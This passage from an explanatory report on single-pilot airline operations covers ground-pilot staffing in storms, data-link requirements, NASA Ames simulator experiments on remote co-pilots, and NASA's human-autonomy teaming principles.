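This assumption fails in a storm. Suppose a storm closes a hub when 20 of the 100 aircraft are heading there. In Matessa and colleagues' example of a closed airport, the captain asks for dedicated support. If all 20 captains do the same, 15 have to wait. If each diversion takes 30 minutes of a ground pilot's time, the last five captains wait an hour and a half. The aircraft in the example is 200 nautical miles out, only about half an hour from its destination.

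If aircraft needed help independently of one another, the chance of 20 needing it at once would be around one in 40 billion billion. But storms regularly close hubs, which can leave many aircraft needing help at once. Shortfalls can then become far more common even if average demand stays the same. If 20 aircraft needed help 5% of the time and none needed it otherwise, the average would still be one aircraft, but five ground pilots would be too few 5% of the time, almost 100 times as often as with independent calls.

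Making everyone a hybrid operator would not help much. If five of ten hybrid operators each gave dedicated support to one aircraft, the other five would be following 95 flights, already close to the usual 20 each. Some diverting captains might manage with ordinary dispatch advice, as crews do today, but captains today have a first officer to help them replan.

The airline could instead keep 20 ground pilots on duty. It would then need 125 people in total, still 80 fewer than now, so storms alone don't rule out sharing ground pilots. But on average 19 of the 20 would have nobody to help. Matessa and colleagues suggest that ground pilots could do other duties while they wait, though they would have to drop these at once when a storm arrived.

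Harbor pilots would add to these totals. If a quarter of the fleet were arriving or departing and each aircraft had its own harbor pilot, the airline would need 25 more people. *Estimating the required number of Harbour Pilots to support airline operations* (2022) gives a more detailed estimate for one low-cost airline at a UK regional airport, based on a simulation that steps through the day's flights event by event. It estimates that the airline would need six harbor pilots per shift, used flexibly for arrivals and departures. The airline would need fewer people overall only if that number was well below the number of first officers replaced. Harbor pilots are least economical on short flights, where climbing and descending take up much of the journey.

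### What the data link must deliver

Every form of ground support depends on the link to the aircraft. Matessa and colleagues set these targets:

| Stage | Delay | Bandwidth (megabits per second) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military reduced-crew flights, mid-2010s | 40 seconds | 0.03 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cargo SPO, ten years later | 10 seconds | 15 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Full SPO, 20 years later | 0.3 seconds | 20 | 1 in 100 million |

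Reliability is given only as a power of ten, which presumably means the chance of failure, without specifying whether it applies to each message or each hour of flight. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, an airliner travels almost 3 kilometres in 40 seconds, 720 metres in 10 seconds and about 22 metres in 0.3 seconds. A 40-second delay is tolerable for a route change in cruise but too long for correcting an approach. A ground first officer also needs enough bandwidth for voice, instrument data and probably live video of the cockpit, while 0.03 megabits per second is suitable mainly for text.

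Matessa and colleagues saw no major technological barrier to meeting the 20-year targets if someone paid for the infrastructure. They expected cockpits to benefit from satellite networks such as OneWeb, which companies were building partly to sell internet access to passengers.

The cockpit links that airlines use for air traffic control meet much looser standards. In 2018, after more than two and a half years of trials, an industry working group reported to the FAA that text messages between controllers and pilots over the SwiftBroadband satellite service met the RCP240 standard, which allows up to 240 seconds for a message and its reply. That is acceptable for aircraft far apart over an ocean. The data communication standards in *FAA PMC Report June 2026* (2026), from RTCA, the US body that develops technical standards for avionics, also cover exchanges with air traffic services, not remote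 control.

The command link for large drones is the closest match to what a ground pilot would need. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, adopted its first standards for this link in 2021, and they apply from 26 November 2026. National regulators have been preparing matching rules, such as Fiji's *SD-ATELCOM Vol VI* (CAAF, 2025).

According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the standards require an aircraft to check who sent a command and that nobody has altered it. The aircraft must also reject an old command that an attacker has recorded and sent again. Other security requirements keep the contents secret and restrict who can use the link.

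Matessa and colleagues expected airliners to keep using the unprotected ACARS text link for another 20 to 30 years and said single-pilot flight would need a secure version. A pilot may notice that a forged text message is wrong, but if the captain is incapacitated, nobody on board could question a forged command to the autopilot. In Matessa and colleagues' example, the cockpit door can also be unlocked from the ground, which gives an attacker another reason to break into the link.

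ICAO's performance figures for the command link to remotely piloted aircraft lag behind its security rules. Its panel on these aircraft has yet to publish values for how well the link must perform, according to Diotalevi's (2026) *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, written for the international air traffic controllers' federation. The panel is checking whether present spacing between aircraft leaves room for the link's delay. When a controller tells a remote pilot to turn, the instruction and the pilot's response may both have to travel over the link, and the aircraft keeps going straight in the meantime. Diotalevi warns that controllers may have to space these aircraft further apart, especially near airports.

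For single-pilot airliners, that would conflict with Johnson's requirement that they add almost nothing to controllers' work. The problem would be worst when a ground operator was flying the aircraft, and smaller when the captain was well and could respond directly. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission has recommended postponing the operating rules for remotely piloted aircraft until November 2030. Those rules cover aircraft with nobody on board at the controls, so an airliner that switched between a captain and a ground pilot would need additional rules.

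Jamming is a separate danger because it can block signals without breaking encryption. Rutten and colleagues cite recent jamming and spoofing (faking) of satellite navigation signals as evidence of aviation's vulnerability. Manufacturers are developing defences but have not published the details. The Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026) also lists interference with satellite navigation on the agenda for the ICAO Council's March 2026 session. Like a storm, jamming across a region would affect many aircraft at once, and if it also blocked their data links, extra ground pilots would not help.

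## Simulator experiments on help from the ground

Between 2012 and 2016, the Ames team ran four simulator experiments to test whether help from the ground could replace help from a second pilot in the cockpit. In most scenarios, something went wrong in flight and the crew had to choose another airport.

### Two pilots in separate rooms

The first experiment changed only where the pilots sat, a comparison Sheridan had suggested at the 2012 meeting. Ten two-pilot crews flew difficult diversions in a basic simulator, sometimes together and sometimes in separate rooms, talking over an open microphone. When apart, the pilots could not see each other, but each had a copy of the cockpit, synchronized with the other's.

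Ligda, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Effectiveness of Advanced Collaboration Tools on Crew Communication in Reduced Crew Operations* that flight performance was no different when the pilots were apart than when they were together. But video recordings showed more confusion when they were apart.

When one pilot turns the altitude knob in a shared cockpit, the other can see it and acknowledge the change with a glance or a nod. Over a microphone, one pilot has to announce the change and the other has to answer. Battiste and colleagues found that pilots in separate places could forget to do this or had to talk a lot to manage it. They were sometimes unsure who had control of the aircraft, whether the other pilot was already changing the altitude, and whether an entry had gone into the flight computer. They also had trouble telling each other where to look on a chart. Doubt about who has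 control is the most serious of these problems, because the spoken handover in an ordinary cockpit exists to prevent it.

Most pilots preferred flying together, and Johnson reports that they rated the separated flights worse for safety, communication and coordination. ALPA cites these simulations as evidence against single-pilot flight and argues that putting nonverbal cues into words would give pilots an impractical number of extra tasks. The flight results don't show that kind of overload, but with only ten crews, the experiment would probably have detected only a large difference.

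### Tools to replace a glance

Ames then built tools to restore what the separated pilots had lost. In autumn 2013, 18 crews of airline pilots tried them in a realistic Boeing 737-900 simulator. Each crew flew six scenarios, including a medical emergency and a fire in a wheel well, with two flights in each of three arrangements:

- both pilots in the cockpit
- the captain in the cockpit and the first officer at a ground station, with a voice link only
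- the same separation, with the collaboration tools added.

In the separated flights, the captain started alone. The captain asked for dedicated support soon after the first problem arose, and the first officer then began doing a co-pilot's work through a duplicate set of controls.

The main tool was a set of six small panels showing who was the pilot flying and who was responsible for the speed, heading, altitude, flight computer and radio. A pilot's own duties appeared in green and the other pilot's in white. When either pilot changed a setting, both stations displayed the change and a voice announced it. Only the pilot accepting the role of pilot flying could switch the colours, much as the second pilot completes a spoken handover. The pilots could also see each other by video and look at the same chart, with one zooming in while the other followed.

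| Average per flight | Together | Apart, voice only | Apart, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights in which the crew chose the same airport as expert pilots | 78% | 81% | 78% |
| Time to deal with all the problems | 17 min 49 s | 17 min 37 s | 18 min 49 s |
| Fuel used per minute | 95.0 lb | 92.5 lb | 94.7 lb |
| Changes of destination in the flight computer | 2.58 | 2.50 | 2.56 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and none of the 108 flights had an accident. But each flight ended once the crew had made its last decision, so no crew had to land. The scenarios also varied a lot, which makes small effects hard to see. Crews sitting together chose a different airport from the experts on 22% of their flights, about as often as the separated crews did, though a different choice was not necessarily unsafe.

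The tools had a clearer effect on conversation. Ligda and colleagues recorded what the separated crews said to each other, and four trained coders split the speech into clauses and sorted them by subject. Crews talked for an average of 7 minutes 56 seconds per flight with the tools and 6 minutes 40 seconds without them. With the tools, they spent more of that talk acknowledging each other and weighing options, and less of it working out what was happening and who was doing what. Ligda and colleagues think the shared displays let the pilots concentrate on the decision. Earlier research had found that crews who performed well in an emergency talked more about plans.

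The change of subject was small, however. The chi-squared value was 18.65 across 13,324 clauses, which gives a Cramér's V of √(18.65 / 13,324), or about 0.04, on a scale of association strength from 0 to 1. With that many clauses, even a slight shift can be statistically significant. The test also treats every clause as independent, although they all came from the same 18 crews. And because the coders compared only the separated flights, their analysis can't show whether the tools restored the conversation of a normal cockpit.

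Ligda and colleagues warn that shared displays could even cause misunderstandings, because two people who see the same chart may wrongly assume they read it the same way and leave things unsaid. The risk would probably grow if the person on the ground had trained as a dispatcher instead of a pilot.

Pilots generally liked the tools but wanted changes. Many captains found the video distracting at times, and a few pilots wanted a camera pointed at the instrument panels to watch the other person's hands. Others asked for fewer spoken announcements and for charts that worked like a tablet app. Lachter, Brandt and colleagues (2014) report in *Toward single pilot operations* that ratings of the single-pilot arrangements were largely favourable but that crews still preferred having two pilots in the cockpit. According to Johnson, pilots thought the concept seemed feasible but didn't like it.

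### Why the ground operator dropped other work

The first officer at the ground station also had a simple dispatcher's job, rerouting other aircraft around storms, but stopped doing it when the captain asked for help. NASA lists trouble helping several aircraft at once among the experiment's main findings.

The recordings suggest why. With the tools, crews spent 49% of the dedicated-support period talking to each other, not counting calls to controllers and checklists read aloud. Someone already talking or listening most of the time can't easily take a call from another captain. An aircraft with a fire also deserves priority over one that only needs a smoother route.

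Battiste and colleagues concluded that a ground operator helping an aircraft in difficulty should not handle any other flights. Airline dispatchers already work much like this, often handing their other flights to colleagues when one has to divert. At a single-pilot airline, each aircraft receiving dedicated support would therefore need its own ground operator.

Crews in the experiment took about 16 minutes from the captain's call for help to their last decision, not counting descent or landing. This is a rough guide to how long each request lasts, and it makes the earlier storm example's figure of half an hour of a ground pilot's time per diversion realistic.

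### Taking over an unfamiliar flight

A ground operator who leaves other work to help one aircraft may know nothing about that flight. In summer 2014, Ames tested whether this matters by comparing hybrid operators, who follow a flight before helping it, with specialists, who take it over with no prior knowledge of it. *Pilot situation awareness and its implications for single pilot operations* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiment, in which 35 commercial pilots each spent a day at the ground station while members of the research team played the captains and controllers.

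As hybrid operators, the pilots followed ten aircraft. After three routine requests, one aircraft asked for dedicated support, and the computer reassigned the others. In half of these scenarios, the aircraft in trouble had already called once about something minor. As specialists, the pilots received a flight with a brief message that it needed help. Each pilot flew two scenarios in each of the three conditions. All the scenarios took place around the Rocky Mountains, where bad weather can close most of the nearby airports at once.

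Every two to four minutes, a tone sounded and a question about the flight or the pilot's workload appeared on a screen. During dedicated support, the three conditions did not differ in how many questions pilots missed or answered correctly. Specialists answered in 5.0 seconds on average, faster than the 6.7 seconds for hybrid operators who had no earlier contact with the aircraft. Hybrid operators who had already spoken to the captain took 5.4 seconds.

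At the end of the day's testing, pilots rated the specialist arrangement slightly safer. Some said they had trouble putting the other aircraft out of mind and had confused one flight's problem with another's, while others forgot the earlier flights at once. Several also pointed out that a real operator's aircraft would be spread across the country, so the operator would learn less about the weather around any one of them by following them all.

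Battiste and colleagues took the result to mean that airlines could choose between hybrid operators and specialists based on cost. This interpretation depends on whether the study could have detected a difference if one existed.

Each pilot worked under all three conditions, which makes the comparison more sensitive than one between separate groups. With 35 pilots, a comparison of two conditions has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation, measured on the differences between each pilot's two results. But the published statistics imply that only 26 pilots had complete data for the speed of answers, and only 22 for workload ratings during dedicated support. That raises the difference detectable with the same probability to about 0.6 standard deviations. The study could easily have missed a real but smaller handicap for specialists.

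Brandt and colleagues tested only for differences between specialists and hybrid operators. To show that the two arrangements are equally good, they would have had to decide in advance how large a difference would be harmless and then show that the data rule out anything larger. Their results make a large handicap for specialists unlikely in these conditions but can't rule out a small one. The clearest differences, in answering speed and perceived safety, favoured the specialists, which makes an undetected advantage for hybrid operators less likely.

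The set-up also helped the specialists. They were at their stations when each scenario began, with nothing else to do, and knew a call was coming. A real specialist might have waited hours for one. The station displayed the information they needed, and the experiment was designed around a fast, high-capacity data link. Brandt and colleagues report ratings and answers to questions, which are weaker evidence than measures of how well the flights went.

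All the scenarios began en route and ended with the descent checklist. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that even a short time spent learning the flight's situation could be too long if a captain had to abandon a take-off or landing. They suggest scheduling help for every departure and arrival, as in the harbor-pilot idea. A harbor pilot would also start out unfamiliar with each flight but would have time to study it first.

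The earlier estimate of six harbor pilots per shift comes from *Estimating the required number of Harbour Pilots to support airline operations*. That study assumes a harbor pilot can do the job, so its result can't show whether captains fly safer approaches with a harbor pilot's help.

### Watching a whole fleet

In the fourth experiment, in early 2016, ground operators no longer flew aircraft. Five certified dispatchers and five airline pilots each worked through two one-hour scenarios in which they monitored many aircraft and made about six diversions. New software compared the positions, clearances, weather and system warnings of all the aircraft and put the most urgent problems on the operator's list. The team had also extended the Emergency Landing Planner and renamed it the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (ACFP). Nearly all the pilots in the previous experiment had liked the planner,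 but most had wanted to see more of how and why it made its choices.

Dispatchers and pilots were very positive about the new station. They said the alerts made monitoring easier, and one praised being able to check the planner's suggestions against airport weather reports. The planner's risk ratings caused more trouble. One participant was "not always sure what the tool was prioritizing: weather, distance, or time", so relied more on personal judgement. That is sensible when a rating is unexplained, but it leaves the operator doing work the planner was supposed to save.

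The station could also take spoken commands and read briefings aloud. The speech system was too unreliable for people to use fully, and it talked over both operators and pilots, which would be poor crew resource management in a human first officer.

Dispatchers liked the idea of more help from the ground better than pilots did. The dispatchers wanted the extra information and tools, and the new station would give them a larger role. The pilots worried about interruptions, as they would have more calls to answer, possibly at bad moments. Each group had five people, so a few individual opinions could also account for some of the difference.

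No group worked without the new tools, so the experiment shows what people thought of them but not whether the tools helped them choose better airports or choose them faster. It does suggest a kind of help that takes less of an operator's time. Six diversions an hour is ten minutes each, compared with about half an hour for a ground pilot who stays with the aircraft until it lands. In the earlier storm example, five operators working at this speed would get to the last of the 20 aircraft after 30 minutes instead of 90. That is still about as long as those aircraft had before reaching the closed airport, and each captain would get a new destination but no help with the radio, checklists and monitoring.

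### One supervisor for several aircraft

Others have continued to work on remote help for a lone pilot. *Development Process for a Remote Co-Pilot to Support Single-Pilot Operation* (Niermann, Ebrecht and colleagues, 2023) describes a German Aerospace Center project to assess single-pilot flight neutrally and identify the technology it would need. In the United States, much of the recent research on ground supervision concerns aircraft with no pilot on board.

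In its project on remotely operated cargo aircraft and air taxis, NASA envisioned that one pilot could manage several aircraft in the future, partly because air cargo was growing while pilots were scarce. According to a notice on NASA's *Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles Subproject*, the project had ended by February 2026.

In one version of the idea, several remote pilots share a larger group of aircraft. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, point out that each pilot must keep switching attention between aircraft and tasks. Queuing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, suits this problem because a controller's call to one aircraft may wait while the pilot deals with another.

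Newer work has echoed the Ames finding that one troubled aircraft absorbs a person's attention. In January 2026, NASA Langley researchers presented a study in which supervisors said they could deal with only one problem at a time. Aerospace America reports that the supervisors worried about the amount of information in mock-ups of a ten-vehicle screen. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would change the task fundamentally and probably require a new display. One expert who attended the presentation took four as a practical limit, but Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, stressed that the number depends on what the supervisor has to do. The evidence came mostly from operators' comments on simulations and still images. During the study's real drone flights, each supervisor watched only one aircraft.

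Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a simulation in which certified pilots successfully supervised four uncrewed aircraft, even in complex situations. The pilots did worse when they had to detect and avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the airspace at the same time from different places. The number of aircraft that need attention at once seems to matter more than the total on the screen.

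On July 15, 2026, Wisk (2026), a Boeing-owned company developing an autonomous air taxi, announced that it and NASA had simulated one ground supervisor managing three autonomous aircraft. Over four days, NASA's air traffic controllers in a full-scale airport simulator at Ames worked with Wisk's supervisors in the company's laboratory. The simulated aircraft flew set routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 kilometres apart in the San Francisco Bay Area. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* reports that the controllers used existing procedures and handled conventional traffic at the same time.

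The teams measured supervisors' response times, task completion times, situation awareness and workload. They assessed workload with the NASA Task Load Index and another rating scale. Wisk says the simulation supports the feasibility of having one person supervise three aircraft, but its announcement gives none of the measurements. The company also wouldn't tell Brinkmann, an aerospace reporter, how many flights it had simulated at a time or per day. Wisk has a strong commercial interest in the result. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026) reports that Wisk considers the ratio essential to making air taxis affordable and has not said when tests might move from the simulator to real flights.

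Annie Cheng, who manages Wisk's operations programme, told Brinkmann that in some scenarios one supervisor had to handle more than one emergency at a time. Ames had concluded that an operator helping an aircraft in trouble should hand their other aircraft to colleagues, so the most useful thing Wisk could publish would be figures on how its supervisors coped with overlapping emergencies.

Supporting a lone airline pilot is a different job from supervising Wisk's air taxi, which has no cockpit and is flown by its automation. Wisk's supervisor has no captain to brief or consult, so the confusion that Ames saw between separated pilots, about who was flying and who had changed what, can't arise in the same form. An airliner's ground operator has to join a captain who is already busy and work with them as a crew. But the captain can keep flying if the ground operator is slow to answer, while an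 air taxi with a busy supervisor has only its automation.

Staffing would also differ. At Wisk's ratio of one supervisor to three aircraft, an operator of 100 air taxis would need 34 supervisors and no pilots on board. A single-pilot airline with the same ratio would need 34 supervisors as well as its 100 captains, and a captain in difficulty would still occupy a supervisor who was also responsible for two other aircraft.

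The ground operator's job is most like a Wisk supervisor's when an airline captain flying alone collapses, because the operator must then supervise an aircraft that nobody on board can fly. Wisk's supervisors do this on every flight, and Wisk is designing its aircraft for it from the start, whereas today's airliners rely on a second pilot to take over.

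## NASA's design principles for human-autonomy teaming

One participant in the early 2016 trial could not tell whether the diversion planner was prioritizing weather, distance or time. The Ames team saw this as an example of a wider problem with automation and wrote a short set of design principles to address it.

### How automation fails the person supervising it

Lachter, Brandt and Shively (2017), in *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming*, list four faults:

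- Automation is brittle. It works well in the situations its designers planned for and can fail abruptly outside them.
- It is opaque, because its displays don't make clear what it is doing or why.
- People misjudge how far to trust it. They rely on it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right.
- People who only supervise it drop "out of the loop" and lose track of the situation.

The faults make each other worse. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic at night. The autopilot shut off, and the crew had to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot shut off. Battiste and colleagues cite the shutdown as an example of a situation that engineers had found no way to automate, so the manual told the pilots to take over. In other cases, engineers did not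 foresee the situation. Either way, pilots get control back when flying is hardest, often with little idea of how the trouble began.

People lose track of what automation is doing partly because watching it gives them little feedback. A pilot flying by hand sees the aircraft respond to each input and notices at once if the response is odd, while a pilot monitoring an autopilot has to spot a rare fault on displays that nearly always look normal. The monitoring pilot also gets less practice at flying. Automation therefore tends to improve routine performance while making people worse at recovering when it fails.

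Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that the 1951 Fitts report, often cited for the claim that people can't monitor, described humans as poor *passive* monitors. A designer can make monitoring less passive by giving the operator a part in the work.

### Three principles from crew resource management

Airlines had already faced a similar problem with human crews. In the 1970s a United crew ran out of fuel, and an Eastern crew crashed while preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear light. The crews knew how to fly but worked badly as teams, and crew resource management (CRM) grew out of accidents like these. Shively, Lachter and colleagues, in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, argue that automation research now faces the same question of how to make full use of every team member.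 Ames took three principles from CRM: transparency, two-way communication and direction by the operator.

Transparency follows from the rule that good crew members understand what their colleagues are doing and why. Shively (2021), in *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)*, divides it into what the system is doing, why, and what to expect next. The early planner violated this principle by ranking airports without giving reasons. Giving reasons that the reader misunderstands also violates it. Pilots found the planner's numerical scores misleading, and Ames replaced them with descriptions in plain English.

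CRM also teaches people to pool what each of them knows, and teaches junior members to speak up. Two-way communication applies this to software. An operator should be able to ask why the planner chose airport A, how certain that choice is and how close airport B came, and to enter facts that the software lacks. A system falls short if it only issues alerts, or if it accepts a command without showing the likely consequences. In 2018, Shively and colleagues thought that automation typically could not evaluate a person's proposal, give reasons for its suggestions or compare options.

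The operator shares a goal with the software by stating it, such as getting a passenger to hospital, so that the software doesn't have to infer it from button presses. A shared language supports both dialogue and transparency. Computers work in quantities, while people tend to sort things into categories and accept an option that is good enough. A dispatcher understands "three nautical miles from the airport" but not what a medical score of 0.9 means.

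The principle of operator direction reflects a crew's need for one person who is responsible for the final decision and makes it explicitly. In the Ames version, the human sets the goals, decides which tasks to hand over and executes the final action. The designers wanted automation to be adaptable, meaning that it changes its role only when the operator tells it to or has agreed to the change earlier. Adaptive automation changes its role on its own, for example by taking over the radio when it detects signs that the pilot is busy. That would break the principle unless the pilot had agreed beforehand, because the pilot might not know who was doing what.

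The principles correspond fairly closely to the four faults. Dialogue makes the system less brittle because a person can supply what the designers left out. Giving reasons for its actions makes the system less opaque and helps people judge when to trust it. Directing the system keeps the operator involved. Experiments are needed to test whether people make better decisions as a result.

### Choosing an airport for a sick passenger

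The planner began as the Emergency Landing Planner (ELP), which NASA developed between 2007 and 2012 for aircraft with fires, physical damage or failed controls. It considers every runway within 150 miles, treats weather and terrain as obstacles, searches for a path to each runway and ranks the results by risk, all in under ten seconds. For each leg of a route, it estimates the probability of success as

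P(leg) = (P(stable) × P(weather)^S)^D

where P(stable) is the chance of success per nautical mile in stable flight, P(weather) is the chance per mile in light weather, S reflects how severe the weather is, and D is the distance. Multiplying the legs together gives the route. The approach adds factors for cloud and visibility, and the runway adds others, including length, width, surface and crosswind.

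With invented values of 0.9999 for P(stable) and 0.999 for P(weather), a 100-mile leg scores 0.990 in clear air (S = 0) and 0.896 through light weather (S = 1). A 130-mile detour in clear air scores 0.987, so it would rank well above the direct route through the weather.

Probability of a safe landing is a sensible measure for choosing where to land a burning aircraft, but it is less useful when several airports are safe and the crew needs the one that best suits a sick passenger. From 2013, NASA therefore extended the planner into the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (ACFP), which also factors in medical facilities, maintenance, passenger facilities and connecting flights. The ACFP covers many aircraft over a much wider area, and operators can set limits such as a minimum runway length.

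*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, describes how the software works at the ground station. It gathers airport broadcasts, weather reports, terrain and runway data, and the aircraft's position and condition. It rates each airport on each factor and combines the ratings into an overall score, giving some factors more weight than others.

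Suppose that an operator is following 30 aircraft over the western United States and one captain reports a critically ill passenger.

1. The operator calls the "Medical Emergency" play, a ready-made plan for this situation. It starts the planner with weights that favour distance to medical care and time to the airport.
2. The planner puts Cheyenne, Wyoming, at the top. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but Cheyenne has a trauma centre 3 nautical miles from the airport and Denver's is farther away.
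3. The operator reads the table of factors, which shows real distances and times, and can check a window with the airport broadcast, runway details and reasons for the rating.
4. If the priorities look wrong, the operator moves the sliders that set the weights and runs the search again. The operator can also ask for a rating of an airport that the planner did not recommend.
5. Once the operator and captain agree, the operator sends the route to the cockpit and the captain asks air traffic control to approve it.

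The table below uses made-up ratings and weights to show why the weights matter. The calculation is a simple weighted average. The medical play gives medical care a weight of 0.5, arrival time 0.3 and everything else 0.2. The last column swaps the weights for medical care and arrival time.

| | Medical care | Arrival time | Everything else | Score with the medical play | Score with the weights swapped |
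|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Denver | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

With these ratings, Cheyenne still ranks first when medical care and arrival time have equal weights. Denver ranks first only when the weight on arrival time is more than a third larger than the weight on medical care. If an operator moves the sliders a long way and Cheyenne stays first, the choice is fairly robust. If a small change reverses the order, the choice is close and probably worth discussing with the captain.

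The example also shows what a person can add. A trauma centre treats serious injuries, but a passenger with a heart attack may need a hospital with a specialist cardiac unit. Shively and colleagues use a similar case to explain two-way communication, noting that a pilot might know more about local medical facilities than the automation. The total time until treatment, flight plus ambulance, matters most to the patient. A weighted average can obscure this total, but a table showing both times lets the operator add them up.

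### The HAT agent

The sliders and tables were part of one planning tool at one ground station. Ames researchers wanted to know whether separate software, called the "HAT agent", could add the same teamwork to many kinds of automation.

In Lachter and colleagues' 2017 diagrams, the agent sits between the operator and the automation. Operators send it requests and questions ("why?", "what if?", "A or B?"). The automation supplies alerts, alternatives, predicted outcomes, its reasoning and its confidence. The agent stores plays, along with each play's goals, the risks to those goals and ways to reduce those risks, and checks the automation for new risks. It also records who has authority over what and holds rules of etiquette for when to interrupt. A "scratch pad" lets operators enter their own plan and see its predicted fuel use, arrival time or risk.

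Lachter, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Point Design*, used thought experiments about cameras and car navigation to explore how widely the idea could apply. A driver might agree beforehand, for example, that the navigation system should change the route only if that would save more than ten minutes. In 2018, Battiste and colleagues wrote that it was still an open question how far one implementation could serve several kinds of automation. They also wrote that their own first agent only mimicked intelligence, because programmers had supplied all of its knowledge.

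Johnson and Vera (2019) argue in *No AI Is an Island* that the need for teamwork should influence which AI capabilities people build, and how. This is a problem for an add-on agent, which can only pass on reasons that the underlying software can provide. The ACFP can provide them because it scores named factors. Lachter and colleagues warned that two-way communication might not suit automation that lacks this structure, for example neural networks. Today's language models are neural networks that will give reasons on request, but a fluent reason may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

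### How the list changed

The wording of the principles changed from one presentation to the next. In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, Shively, Brandt and colleagues (2016) listed two-way dialogue, shared goals, shared language, trust and flexibility, and ended with "Shared fate?" (question mark in the original). Unlike a co-pilot, software does not share the captain's stake in a safe landing, which is one limit on the comparison with a human crew. The team's later lists omitted shared fate.

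In April 2017 the Ames list had eight items under two headings, two-way communication and an interface directed by the user. Lachter and colleagues named only those two ideas as key tenets in the summary of their talk. By July the list had ten items, including shared information about threats. The team tested a version with three principles, the third being transparency, and Battiste and colleagues kept that version in 2018. The change from two principles to three was mostly a regrouping, since the longer lists already included transparency.

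Shively made a larger change in his 2021 list, keeping the three principles, adding two and noting that the list was not exhaustive. One addition was shared situation awareness, in which the human and the software have the same picture of how the system works, what state it is in and what outside factors are affecting it. Shively left open how to ensure this or measure it continually.

The other was meaningful human control, which he defined as the ability to make informed choices in time to affect what happens. A red button alone does not provide this. On his questionnaire, operators rate from 1 to 7 whether they had the options, time and information they needed, a workable interface and a low enough workload.

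The three older principles describe features that a designer can build, while the two new ones describe results that those features should produce. A design could have all the features without producing the results if, for example, an operator had a clear table, working sliders and sole power to execute a diversion, but only ten seconds to decide.

NASA's more recent work on teaming, done at Langley, covers aviation broadly, especially electric air taxis, and sets a stricter standard for calling a machine a teammate. Neogi and colleagues write that a teammate must be able to scan its environment, make decisions and learn from what happens, with more autonomy than current systems have. Tokadlı and Dorneich likewise concluded in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies* (2023) that current automation is not yet a true teammate. By that standard the ACFP is a well-designed tool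 rather than a teammate, though a tool may be all that a dispatcher needs.

Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation*, identify questions that still need research: how new divisions of work affect the whole team, how well people in such teams can save a flight from unforeseen dangers, how to assure that machine-learning components are correct and harmless, and what makes communication between humans and machines clear, timely and accurate. Ames had started with the question about communication.

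### The cost of explaining and approving

Reading a table of factors takes attention, which is scarce in an emergency. Shively describes a Goldilocks problem, in which too little information confuses a pilot and too much overloads them. Lachter and colleagues accept that full two-way communication may not be suitable in urgent situations.

Their main reply is that people can agree on goals, weights and roles in advance, then call up the whole package in seconds, as crews do with standard procedures. This should work for a sick passenger or a closed airport, which airlines can foresee. But brittleness is a problem in situations nobody foresaw. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in more than 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. A prepared plan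 would have helped little there, and the crew would have needed explanations when they had the least time for them.

Requiring a person to execute every action also creates a queue when, for example, 20 aircraft divert around a storm. A hurried operator may clear the queue by accepting the top option on each list, and is then responsible for the decisions without having used much judgement.

To address the bottleneck, the designers use a working agreement, which sets out in advance how much the automation may do alone. Shively describes three settings. On "auto", the software acts and informs the operator. On "veto", it presents a solution and carries it out unless the operator intervenes. On "select", it offers several options and waits for the operator to choose. An agreement can also set thresholds, so that the software doesn't propose a new route every time the wind shifts slightly. Shively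 calls such agreements a path to full autonomy, because the human can do less as the automation improves and trust grows.

That clears the queue by loosening the 2018 rule that only the human executes the final action. The veto setting is especially awkward because an operator who is busy with another aircraft approves an action by not responding.

The designers rely on transparency to prevent rubber-stamping, since an operator who sees the reasons for a recommendation should be better able to reject a bad one. Testing this requires trials in which some recommendations are bad, because people may like a display without catching more errors with it. Shively's questionnaire could identify operators who felt rushed, but not those who were happy with a poor choice.

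Operator direction also depends on the operator being fit to be in charge. In their full 2016 paper, Shively and colleagues described a case in which a lone pilot approaching Washington disconnects the autopilot at 424 feet and turns towards the White House, less than 30 seconds away. The automation warns the pilot and calculates the last moment at which the turn can be corrected. When the pilot doesn't correct it, the automation locks the pilot out, steers back on course and alerts the dispatcher, who can return control to the pilot.

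On this flight, the software is now supervising the captain. The team's diagrams of who works with whom were almost the same for this flight as for an ordinary diversion, and the team concluded that authority probably had to be explicit in the design. By 2018 they had accepted that automation might take control in extreme cases. A single-pilot airliner would need rules for that written before the flight. The rules would also have to guard against false alarms, because a mistaken lockout at 424 feet would take control from a healthy captain just before landing.

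## Delegating to automation through plays

Calling a play, as the operator did for the sick passenger, lets a person direct automation without commanding every step. A play is a named plan that sets a goal and divides the tasks between the human and the automation.

### From football to drones

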